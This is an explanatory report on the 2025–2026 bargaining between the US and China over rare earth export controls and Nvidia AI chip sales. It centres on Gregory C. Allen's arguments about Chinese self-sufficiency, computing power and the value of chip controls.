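# Gregory C. Allen on China's rare earth controls and the bargaining over AI chips in 2025

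## What did the two countries restrict in 2025, and how did chips enter the trade talks?

In 2025 China and the United States each restricted exports that the other's industries depended on, then bargained over the restrictions. Export controls forbid selling an item abroad or require a licence to do so. China's controls covered rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are essential for strong, heat-resistant magnets. They also covered the magnets and the technology for making them. The American controls, which began in 2022, limit China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. US officials had long defended the chip controls as national security measures, but in July 2025 the government let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, resume selling one of its products in China. Two cabinet members described the decision as part of a deal that also covered magnets.

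Gregory C. Allen, an American analyst of AI and semiconductor policy, argued publicly against selling the chips. He worries that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority, as Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026) summarised his view for NPR in *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*. Allen oversaw the Pentagon's AI strategy at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before moving in April 2022 to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2022). He announced his departure in April 2026, in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, and now heads Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies (SEMICON Taiwan, *Mr. Gregory Allen*).

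### Rare earths and the refining bottleneck

Gracelin Baskaran, who directs CSIS's critical minerals programme, called the name "rare earths" a misnomer in CSIS's *Analyzing the Escalating U.S.-China Trade Conflict and Rare Earth Export Restrictions* (2025), a press briefing of 15 April, because small quantities turn up almost everywhere. The capacity to separate them is scarce, however. The metals occur together in the same ores and behave almost alike in chemical reactions, so a refinery dissolves the ore and passes the solution through solvents repeatedly, with each pass leaving it slightly richer in one metal than in its neighbours. A country with a mine but no refinery has to send its ore to a refinery elsewhere, usually in China.

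In CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (October 2025), Baskaran put China's share at roughly 70 per cent of rare earth mining, 90 per cent of separation and processing, and 93 per cent of magnet manufacturing. China processes close to 100 per cent of the heavy rare earths. Two of these, dysprosium and terbium, matter most for magnets because a little of either keeps a magnet from losing its strength when hot, as in a car's motor or a missile's steering fins.

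Money alone is not enough to end other countries' dependence on China for rare earths. China banned the export of its extraction and separation technology in December 2023, and Baskaran told the April briefing that the United States, Canada and Australia had never learned parts of the process. That is slightly overstated, since the Australian company Lynas has separated light rare earths in Malaysia for more than a decade. But American production is far smaller than China's. MP Materials, the main American producer, expected to be making 1,000 tons of magnets a year by the end of 2025, while China made 138,000 tons in 2018, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*.

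A government in this position can restrict exports without banning them. Baskaran described a range of export restrictions, from licensing, the mildest, through quotas and tariffs to an outright ban. Under licensing, every exporter must apply for permission, which officials may well grant. But officials also decide how quickly to review applications and how many to approve for buyers in a given country, and they can change both from month to month without announcing it. A factory with a few weeks' stock of magnets can run out while its supplier waits for Beijing to approve a license.

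### From the April tariffs to the London framework

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump added a 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods to the two rounds of 10 per cent that the US government had already imposed over the fentanyl trade. Two days later China's Ministry of Commerce responded with measures that included a licence requirement for exports of seven rare earths, most of them heavy, and of magnets containing them. It also barred 16 American firms, 15 of them in defence and aerospace, from receiving Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses.

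On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had made the H20 for the Chinese market, weakening the chip to meet American limits. On 15 April the company disclosed the order and said it expected a $5.5 billion charge for stock and commitments it could no longer use. It said officials had justified the order by the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a reason unrelated to tariffs or magnets.

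By then the two countries had raised their tariffs on each other above 100 per cent. Negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and agreed to bring most of them down for 90 days. China also agreed to take American companies off its trade blacklist, which would have restored their access to rare earths. But on 13 May the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend AI chips, made by the Chinese technology company Huawei, could breach American export rules. Beijing protested that this undermined the agreement, and American officials complained that the magnets were not arriving.

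According to CSIS, exporters had filed hundreds of applications for rare earth export licences since April, and Chinese officials had approved an estimated 25 per cent of them by June. Shortages disrupted car production. Ford closed the Chicago plant that builds the Explorer for a week in May, Suzuki suspended production of the Swift, and several European parts makers shut down lines. China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare earth magnets in May, according to its customs figures, about 74 per cent less than a year earlier. Only some 46 tonnes went to the United States.

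It is harder to say how much of that fall was deliberate. Baskaran and her co-author Meredith Schwartz judged in June that Beijing was using the bureaucratic slowdown as leverage. In April, however, Baskaran had expected exports to stop for 30 to 60 days because the ministry had not yet built its licensing system. All of May falls within that window, so the monthly totals cannot distinguish a backlog from deliberate delay.

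Washington retaliated with controls of its own. On 28 May it directed American suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to Chinese customers, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that the government would begin revoking Chinese students' visas. Around the same time, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of ethane, a raw material for plastics. China buys almost all of its imported ethane from the United States. Ethane had no obvious military importance, but restricting it was useful because Chinese chemical plants would find it hard to replace.

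Officials finalised a framework on 11 June after two days of talks in London. China would supply rare earths and magnets "up front". The United States would keep tariffs totalling 55 per cent and continue to admit Chinese students, while China would keep tariffs of 10 per cent. In early July the United States also lifted its curbs on design software and ethane. China's magnet exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes in June, and shipments to the United States rose more than sevenfold from May. Total magnet exports passed 6,000 tonnes in August, well above the 2024 monthly average.

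### The H20 and the magnets

The London terms that CSIS set out in June did not include AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side, told Congress that month that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences for the H20.

The next day US officials gave a different account of what they had agreed. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the H20 restriction had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". These statements, from the two cabinet members closest to the matter, are the best evidence that a trade took place, but they are hard to reconcile with Bessent's testimony from a month earlier. China's commerce ministry did not confirm them. It said on 18 July that the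 US had offered the approval on its own initiative, but it could be expected to say this whether or not it had asked for the chip.

The officials' statements establish that they counted the H20 as part of the bargain by July, but not why the government restricted the chip in April. Explanations for that are inferred from the timing. The H20 order came five days after China's licensing rule, and the reversal came less than two weeks after Washington lifted the curbs on software and ethane. Some observers concluded that the administration had restricted the chip in order to have something to give back. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits others. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied hard for the chip and met Trump a few days before the reversal, and Lutnick made the commercial argument that selling China an inferior chip would keep its developers dependent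 on American technology.

Trump confirmed on 11 August that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the AI chips they sold in China under the new licences. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and they later discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

### The rules of 9 October

The two governments had meanwhile extended their tariff truce to 10 November. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. A listed company could buy these goods through an unlisted subsidiary, which the department regarded as a loophole. On 30 September, its Bureau of Industry and Security published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the licence requirement to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule immediately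 applied to thousands of Chinese companies.

On 9 October, possibly in response, China's commerce ministry added five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) to the seven it already controlled. This was three weeks before Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were to meet in South Korea. The ministry also added processing equipment, some battery and graphite materials and certain industrial diamonds. More significantly, it changed whose sales needed China's permission.

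Until then, China's licensing rules covered only goods leaving China. From 1 December 2025, a company in Japan would have needed Beijing's approval to sell a Japanese magnet to a customer in Germany if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the magnet's value. Ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in a hundred-dollar magnet would have been enough. The company would also have needed approval if the magnet had been made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology, wherever the metal came from. The rules applied in the same way to certain materials for making semiconductors.

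CSIS called this China's first use of the foreign direct product rule. The American rule, which dates from 1959, lets Washington control foreign goods made with US technology, and Washington has used it to keep chips from China. The US also has a content test, but it is far looser than China's. For most goods bound for China, US jurisdiction begins when controlled American content reaches 25 per cent of the value.

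Approval would then depend on the buyer. The ministry would generally refuse companies with any affiliation to a foreign military, and it said it would reject all requests for military use. It would also generally refuse firms on China's own control lists and subsidiaries they owned by half or more, a rule that closely copied one Washington had published nine days earlier. Officials would decide case by case on applications involving advanced semiconductors, which included logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, the newest memory chips, and the equipment for making and testing chips. This gave Beijing a say in the supply chain for the products that the United States was withholding from China. Chinese citizens would also need permission to work on rare earth mining, refining or magnet projects abroad.

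Trump responded on 10 October by threatening to impose an additional 100 per cent tariff and to control exports of critical software, both from 1 November, but neither measure took effect.

### What the Busan truce suspended

Trump and Xi reached a truce when they met in Busan on 30 October. Under it, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period and halved its fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent. Both sides also suspended the special port fees they had begun to charge on each other's ships.

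The truce removed the threat to control foreign-made goods but left in place China's licensing of the first seven rare earths, which had stopped the car plants in May. The White House said after the meeting that China would issue general licences for American users, which it described as the effective end of the controls dating back to 2023. In its published account, China promised only to suspend the October measures. More than a year later, China's narrower account looks accurate, because exporters of dysprosium, terbium and the other five still need a licence for each case, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

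The American chip controls stayed in force as well, and neither government listed AI chip sales among the terms. Trump said he and Xi had discussed chips in general but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line.

### The H200 and the truce in 2026

Less than six weeks after Busan, in December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. The government's share rose to 25 per cent and took the form of a tariff, which applies when the chips enter the United States on their way from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, but notes that the decision followed months of lobbying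 by Huang. No official has described the H200 sales as an exchange for magnets, although Lutnick described the H20 sales that way.

Washington approved about ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the two presidents held a summit in Beijing in May. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The obstacle was on the Chinese side, as Beijing was in no hurry to buy them. That month *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing was about to allow limited purchases to ease a shortage of computing power for training AI models, while still aiming to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones.

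ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 chips delivered under Chinese import licences in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, and several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the latest quarter.

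The truce was due to lapse on 10 November 2026, but both governments renewed it for two months the day before. Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying in September, when Trump and Xi met in Washington, that the extension would give them "more time to see what we can do on the economic front". A plan to cut tariffs on $60 billion of goods was still unfinished. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the return of the Affiliates Rule to the truce's new end date in January.

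China separately suspended its export restrictions on critical minerals bound for the United States. That suspension was to end on 27 November, but China also extended it, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported. In early December the main measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| China's licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force, no end date |
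| China's wider mineral controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's curbs on critical minerals bound for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| US extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US ban on direct exports of Blackwell chips to China | In force |

Washington added chip controls despite the renewal. A new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also tightens controls on sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because of the risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day, for the third time that year, and parted on warm terms without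 resolving their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

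## How does Allen explain China's retaliation and its drive for self-sufficiency?

According to Allen, China retaliates against US restrictions to deter further ones. But its effort to replace foreign chips and chipmaking equipment began before the US chip controls, and he thinks it would continue whatever Washington did. If he is right, a trade deal might persuade China to pause its mineral controls, but it could not secure a lasting Chinese market for American chips.

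Allen set out this view in 2023, in CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, some months after the chip controls began in October 2022. He drew on dozens of interviews with chip executives and officials, and on Chinese speeches and policy documents. He warned that the reasoning of China's top leaders is notoriously hard to establish, since they have learned to be vague about industrial policy. He therefore inferred much of his account from what they have said and funded.

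### Four aims

Allen thought Beijing had four aims: to limit its exposure to foreign economic pressure, deter more of it, make other countries more dependent on China, and gain the economic and security benefits of AI. He thought commentators who asked mainly how China would retaliate were confusing means with ends, because China wanted the technology, and punishing the United States was useful only if it prevented further restrictions.

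China imported more than $350 billion worth of chips in 2020, more than it spent on imported oil. Allen thought a total chip embargo was likely if China invaded Taiwan, and he called the prospect "economically apocalyptic" for China.

China made other countries dependent on it partly by buying from them. In 2021 it was the largest market for chipmaking equipment, with 26 per cent of world demand, and it had previously shut foreign sellers out of its markets in industries ranging from wine to basketball broadcasts. Beijing also wanted power as a supplier. Allen quoted an April 2020 speech in which Xi said, "We must tighten international production chains' dependence on China", so that the threat of cutting off supplies would deter other countries. Allen thought the likely sources of that power were rare earths and older types of chips, which cars and appliances still need and in which China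 was investing more than any other country.

By early 2023 China had stalled mergers involving American chip companies and opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips. Allen expected Micron to fail the review, and in May regulators barred its chips from critical infrastructure. He thought China might eventually restrict rare earths too, but that Beijing had so far expected this to do more harm than good.

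### Minerals as a warning

In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Allen responded that month in TIME's *China Is Striking Back in the Tech War With the U.S.* (2023). Beijing had not said that the measure was a reply to the chip controls, but Allen had no doubt that it was. He called it a probable "warning shot". Other countries could replace China's supply of both metals fairly easily, because the metals are by-products of aluminium and zinc mining. The measure mattered because China could do the same with rare earths.

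Allen wrote that a rare earth ban would hurt far more, but that replacing China would still be a question of political will. Many countries have the ore, and their governments could pay for refineries and speed up permits. China, by contrast, lacked the technology to replace foreign chipmaking equipment. A rare earth ban would also make foreign companies distrust Chinese suppliers of everything else. According to Allen, this was why the Biden administration believed it had "escalation dominance", meaning that China could hurt the United States only by hurting itself more.

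Events in 2025 went against much of this reasoning. The first rare earth rule soon halted some car production, and Washington dropped its newest controls in the settlement that restored magnet supplies. Political will may not be enough, since China has banned exports of refining technology that American companies never fully learned. In the CSIS report, Allen had pointed to the rush to develop new mines and refineries after China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, but China still dominated refining fifteen years later.

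Allen acknowledged that new supplies would take time but did not estimate how long. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a 2026 briefing on American dependence, forecasts that most new projects will not reach scale before about 2035. Until then, China can keep using its leverage. Allen's longer-term forecast has held up better. In *China’s rare earth clampdown backfired*, Baskaran argued in 2026 that the restrictions had accelerated international cooperation that could eventually weaken China's grip.

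Allen wrote these comments almost two years before China restricted rare earths, so they show what he expected of such controls rather than how he judged the 2025 rules. His CSIS paper *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* appeared eight days after China banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States in December 2024. It discusses a Chinese antitrust investigation of Nvidia as the retaliation but does not mention the ban.

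### ZTE and YMTC

Allen considers April 2018 the decisive moment in China's chip strategy. That month, Washington barred ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American chips. ZTE had illegally sold products containing American chips to Iran. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $1.2 billion fine, but then broke the terms of its settlement and made false statements to US officials. Telecommunications standards specify many of the chips it could no longer buy, so ZTE had no substitute and its production stopped. Within months it was close to bankruptcy, and it survived because Trump intervened at Xi's personal request.

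Allen traced the effect on Beijing through research, speeches and spending. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers, seven of them directly related to semiconductors. In November a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the national legislature's leaders that China must learn from the ban to "avoid repeating this disaster". The national chip fund, launched with $21 billion in 2014, received another $35 billion in 2019. Officials also shifted subsidies from the most profitable opportunities to products China could not make itself.

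China's policy of self-sufficiency predates the ZTE case, however. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, already aimed to replace imported chips. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* cites a 2017 estimate that China had earmarked $160 billion in subsidies for the industry. Allen claims that ZTE turned self-sufficiency from one desirable economic goal among many into an urgent matter of national security. He also considers other events of those years important, including US sanctions on Huawei and the Dutch government's refusal to let China buy the most advanced lithography machines.

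The memory maker YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its operations, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen (2025) cited in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December 2025 written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it full time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then, so Allen concluded that it was acting on fear of future ones. Washington put the company on the Entity List in December 2022, and Allen wrote in his 2024 report that one of the main reasons was YMTC's long effort to help develop Chinese alternatives to American equipment.

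Chinese firms behaved similarly in 2024. In late July, Reuters reported that Washington was likely to restrict the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. By early August Chinese companies were stockpiling it, though the rule did not come until December. These cases support Allen's view that Chinese companies respond to the controls they expect as well as those in force, and that relaxing one rule will not necessarily reassure them. But American actions had given them good reason to expect controls.

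### Wanting chips and being able to make them

Allen accepts that the chip controls increased the desire for self-sufficiency among Chinese officials and companies. But he denies that this amounts to faster progress, which "depends upon more than just desire". Critics of the controls often argue that they do speed up China's progress, by giving Chinese companies a reason to build their own technology.

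One obstacle is that an advanced chip factory needs a complete set of machines, so a Chinese company that masters one type gains little while the others remain unavailable. Equipment makers also improve their machines by learning from customers who use them, but factories avoid buying machines that do not yet work well. More money would not necessarily solve these problems. A US official told Allen in 2023 that China's chip subsidies already exceeded what the industry could use productively, and 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed in the first eight months of 2022. China had planned to mass-produce extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips, by 2023, but that year its leading lithography company was building prototypes equivalent to machines that the Dutch company ASML had produced in volume about fifteen years earlier.

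In his testimony, Allen cited a 2024 analysis by the equity research firm Bernstein Research, which found that China would probably beat its 2025 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen inferred that China's progress depends more on how complex each part of the industry is than on how tightly the United States restricts it. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that controls always speed up China's progress, but it cannot show how much they slow it, because Washington chose to restrict some of the technologies that were hardest to make.

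Allen's evidence also suggests that China's desire for self-sufficiency can produce capability over time. An American chip executive told him that Beijing hardly needed a policy against American chips, because Washington's actions had frightened Chinese firms enough to avoid them. That fear also helped Chinese equipment makers find customers willing to try their machines. YMTC formed several new partnerships with domestic equipment makers as part of its 2019 campaign. Allen accepts that the controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms. MeriTalk quoted him as saying at the December 2025 hearing that China could design decent chips but not make them, and that this "entirely hinges" on keeping foreign equipment out. His distinction between desire and capability therefore depends on enforcement of the controls.

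### Could US policy change China's aim?

Allen told the senators that no policy the United States could articulate would persuade China to give up its goal of replacing American technology. He pointed out that China had built up its solar and electric car industries without any US export controls to provoke it. In 2023 he had argued that by the time Biden took office, China's leaders had already decided that they could never trust the United States on semiconductors. In his view, Washington should therefore stop trying to talk Beijing out of self-sufficiency and instead try to make the strategy fail.

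The chip sales of 2025 and 2026 are a partial test of Allen's explanation, and Beijing's response was consistent with it. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and at first blocked imports of the H200, a decision Allen discussed in the podcast episode *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*.

But a China willing to depend on American chips might have behaved in much the same way, because the licences were revocable and Washington had already reversed itself once on the H20. The United States has not offered China stable access to its best chips since 2022, and Beijing probably would not believe such an offer. So Allen's claim remains largely untested. The claim also concerns only whether China would abandon its aim, not how urgently China pursues it. Allen's account of ZTE is evidence that an American decision can change that urgency.

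Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, is more optimistic about engagement. She argued in 2025 that the more China relies on American technology, the harder it will be for Beijing to use rare earths as a weapon. This could be true while the reliance lasts, but Beijing's reluctance to buy the H20 and H200 chips suggests that it does not intend to let that reliance grow.

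### Who started the cycle?

The best case for blaming Washington for China's retaliation begins with how little China used its minerals as leverage before the chip controls. During the trade war of 2019 and 2020, Beijing threatened to restrict rare earths but did not, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China’s Rare Earths Chokehold*. China passed an Export Control Law in 2020 that claimed authority over companies abroad. But CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes the gallium and germanium rules of July 2023 as the moment when Beijing tested its new powers, after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had all restricted chip technology.

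Even then, China was restrained. Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* dates the change to December 2024, when Beijing imposed a mineral ban within 24 hours of new American chip controls. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* calls this the first time China restricted minerals in direct response to technology controls, which conflicts with Allen's certainty about the 2023 rules. By October 2025, Beijing was copying American rules on foreign-made goods and on subsidiaries. On this reading, the United States gave China both a reason to build its own export control system and a model for it.

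The sequence of events supports that reading for the legal system, but it does not explain why China was willing to use minerals as a weapon. Chou recalls in *China's Bureaucratic Playbook* that China cut off mineral exports to Japan in 2010 after a dispute over the Senkaku Islands. That was eight years before the ZTE ban and twelve before the chip controls. Beijing never announced the cut-off and denied it at the time, whereas in 2025 it published its rules and enforced them through licences. Chou doubts that American policy is the main cause even now. He argues that Beijing uses shortages and licensing delays to obtain foreign technology and extend its control over whole supply chains.

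The answer also depends on which event one starts from. DIIS's *China's response to the US tech war* notes that some analysts regard Made in China 2025 as the trigger, and Allen likewise traces China's search for self-sufficiency to that plan or earlier. If one starts with ZTE, the United States moved first, but the company had violated American law and then its settlement. Chinese leaders could still conclude from the case that the United States was able to cripple any of their technology companies.

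Combs (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, gave a more immediate cause for the rare earth rule of April 2025, Trump's tariffs. China had matched the tariffs exactly, but it sells more to the United States than it buys, so equal tariffs hurt it more. It restricted rare earths to make up the difference. Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, also names American semiconductor controls as a cause. If Combs is right, Trump's tariffs provoked the rare earth restrictions, and the H20 licences that Lutnick linked to magnets were a concession on chips in return for easing them.

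## What does Allen think the United States loses by selling the chips?

Allen thinks that by selling AI chips to China, the United States gives up its largest advantage in AI for very little in return. China is short of computing power, and he thinks earlier American export controls have kept its chipmakers from making up the shortage. He expects Beijing to keep building replacements no matter how many American chips it buys. The Trump administration and Nvidia argue that China will have less reason to make its own chips if it uses American ones.

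### Computing power

In his December 2025 testimony, Allen said that greater computing resources were the United States' largest single advantage over China in AI. Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres. The largest cluster in March 2025 had more than 200,000 of these chips, and its owner planned to expand it to more than a million. Allen thought it "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first million-chip cluster if the Biden administration had not blocked chip exports.

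He did not explain how he reached that conclusion. At the prices he gave, $25,000 to $60,000 a chip, a million chips would cost $25 billion to $60 billion, and he offered no evidence that a Chinese company was ready to spend that much.

He had better evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were its most severe problem, and that tighter American controls would widen the gap in AI adoption "in the short term". Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

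On his podcast in January 2026, Allen also cited Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. Lin had said that American computing power was "one to two orders of magnitude ahead", or 10 to 100 times greater, and that serving existing customers used most of Alibaba's computing power. Lin gave Chinese companies a 20 per cent chance of leading the world within three to five years. Allen inferred that a lead in computing power compounds. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a company with few to spare tests fewer ideas. These executives have an interest in obtaining more chips, and Allen speculated that Lin's remarks were partly a plea to Xi to let Alibaba buy them.

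Allen had already used this argument against the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* quotes him on the podcast in August 2025: "all the best Chinese AI companies say: buying H20s would help". The White House had compared the AI race to the space race, and Allen pointed out that selling computers to the Soviet space programme was illegal during the Cold War.

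The H200 decision allowed sales of a better chip, potentially in large numbers. The January 2026 rule capped sales to China at half the number of each chip already sold in the United States. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security estimated that this would allow the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s at first. Allen said that was enough for a world-class computing facility, but he expected the leading Chinese companies to divide the chips, with each getting perhaps 100,000 to 200,000.

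He also doubted that the rule would keep the chips from China's military. It requires exporters to certify that military and intelligence agencies will not use them. Allen recalled that the Biden administration had banned sales to the whole country because it found that earlier restrictions of this kind did not work. He said Chinese companies were willing to lie to Nvidia, and Nvidia had no credible way of telling which ones.

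Albergotti (2025) reported in *The biggest fear in the AI race* that American AI companies feared Chinese competitors would use H200s to sell cheap AI services around the world. Allen told him that Chinese firms were willing to lose hundreds of billions of dollars to gain market share. White House officials thought the danger was small because they expected too few chips to reach China to matter, and the government could limit the number through licences.

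Despite the shortage, Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones. Albergotti wrote in December 2025 that China was "right on the heels of the US" in AI capability. One reason may be distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another is that Chinese developers use far more American chips than Washington has licensed. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is roughly a million chips.

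These estimates support Allen's view that Chinese developers need American chips, but they also suggest that the controls have withheld much less than he wanted. He told the senators that the government had implemented its strategy badly, though he still thought the strategy had contributed significantly to the American lead.

### Huawei and SMIC

Huawei is Allen's main example of a competitor that the controls held back. In August 2018 it became the second company to launch a 7-nanometre phone processor, weeks behind Apple. (The figure names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) In mid-2019 it launched the Ascend 910, a 7-nanometre AI chip that TSMC manufactured. Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020.

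Around the same time, the Chinese Communist Party ordered government agencies and many state-owned enterprises to stop using foreign technology within three years. Huawei was preparing to take over much of that business. But in 2020 the first Trump administration tightened restrictions on Huawei and cut it off from TSMC for a time, so Huawei could not meet demand. Allen therefore counts Nvidia among the main beneficiaries of the early controls. In August 2025 he answered Nvidia's complaints about lost business by saying, "Chinese policy is so bad for your business."

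An Nvidia spokesman told Albergotti that this view showed a fundamental misunderstanding of competition and that controls "only fueled America's foreign competitors". Huang had said earlier in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Huawei was early, but that does not show it would have overtaken Nvidia. AMD launched a 7 nm data-centre chip made by TSMC in 2018, before either of them, and still remained far behind Nvidia. The three-year order, as Allen described it to the Senate, also did not cover private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which are among the largest buyers of AI chips. It is easier to show that losing TSMC hurt Huawei, because SMIC, the best Chinese alternative, was behind TSMC.

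SMIC reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in April 2018, but export controls prevented delivery. Allen testified that the company had been stuck at 7 nm for years and might remain there for years more. He thought that without the controls, Chinese chipmakers might be equal or nearly equal to the world's best.

SMIC has kept improving, however. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a chip in a Huawei phone was made with a denser SMIC process, though still less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes SMIC engineers working around the clock to increase output of 14 nm and 7 nm chips. A chipmaker can print such chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, argue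 that China can still import too many of these machines because the rules rely on what buyers say they will make. They consider making logic chips, which do the calculations, China's most serious bottleneck, ahead of memory and packaging.

China has also begun to make some of the equipment itself. On *The AI Power Podcast*, which he now hosts, Allen discussed a 2026 report that a Shanghai company had started manufacturing the more advanced immersion type of DUV machine. According to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, these machines trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality, and are better suited to making memory and supporting chips than processors. The memory maker CXMT was on track for about 10 per cent of the world market for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. There are also reports of a Chinese EUV prototype, but a prototype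 is a long way from a machine that can run in a factory every day.

This evidence bears more directly on equipment than on the H20 or H200. Selling China a finished Nvidia chip does not give SMIC a better lithography machine, and it may take customers away from Huawei. Allen considers the equipment controls the most important the United States has. Those controls left China short of good AI chips, which Nvidia can now supply. "Huawei chips are lousy," he told Albergotti, and he was confident that Nvidia would therefore sell a lot of chips in China.

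### Would American chips keep China dependent?

The administration planned to let approved Chinese buyers stay about 18 months behind the state of the art. Officials hoped this would keep China "hooked" on American technology and slow its efforts to replace it. Their argument depends partly on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use. A company that has written its programs for CUDA must rewrite and test much of its code to use Huawei's chips. If few companies do so, Huawei's software attracts fewer developers and improves more slowly. Nvidia made its own version of the argument in a statement quoted in Outlook Business' *Paying the Chip Toll*, saying that "America cannot repeat 5G and lose telecommunication leadership."

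Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, pointed out that the United States had sold slightly outdated technology abroad for decades while keeping the best for itself. He argued that the stricter controls had not stopped Huawei from building systems that could train large models, but had given everyone in China a reason to escape American leverage. The Cipher Brief similarly concludes that the controls gained the United States time but promoted Chinese self-reliance.

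Allen replied that China pursues self-reliance with or without controls. The United States did not restrict exports of the machines that make solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. The Chinese company Naura is a leading domestic supplier of both solar and chipmaking equipment. The two kinds of equipment are similar, but solar equipment is simpler, and Allen thinks this is why China caught up in solar equipment but not in chipmaking equipment. He drew the same lesson from Bernstein's finding that China was doing better in chip design and manufacturing than in equipment.

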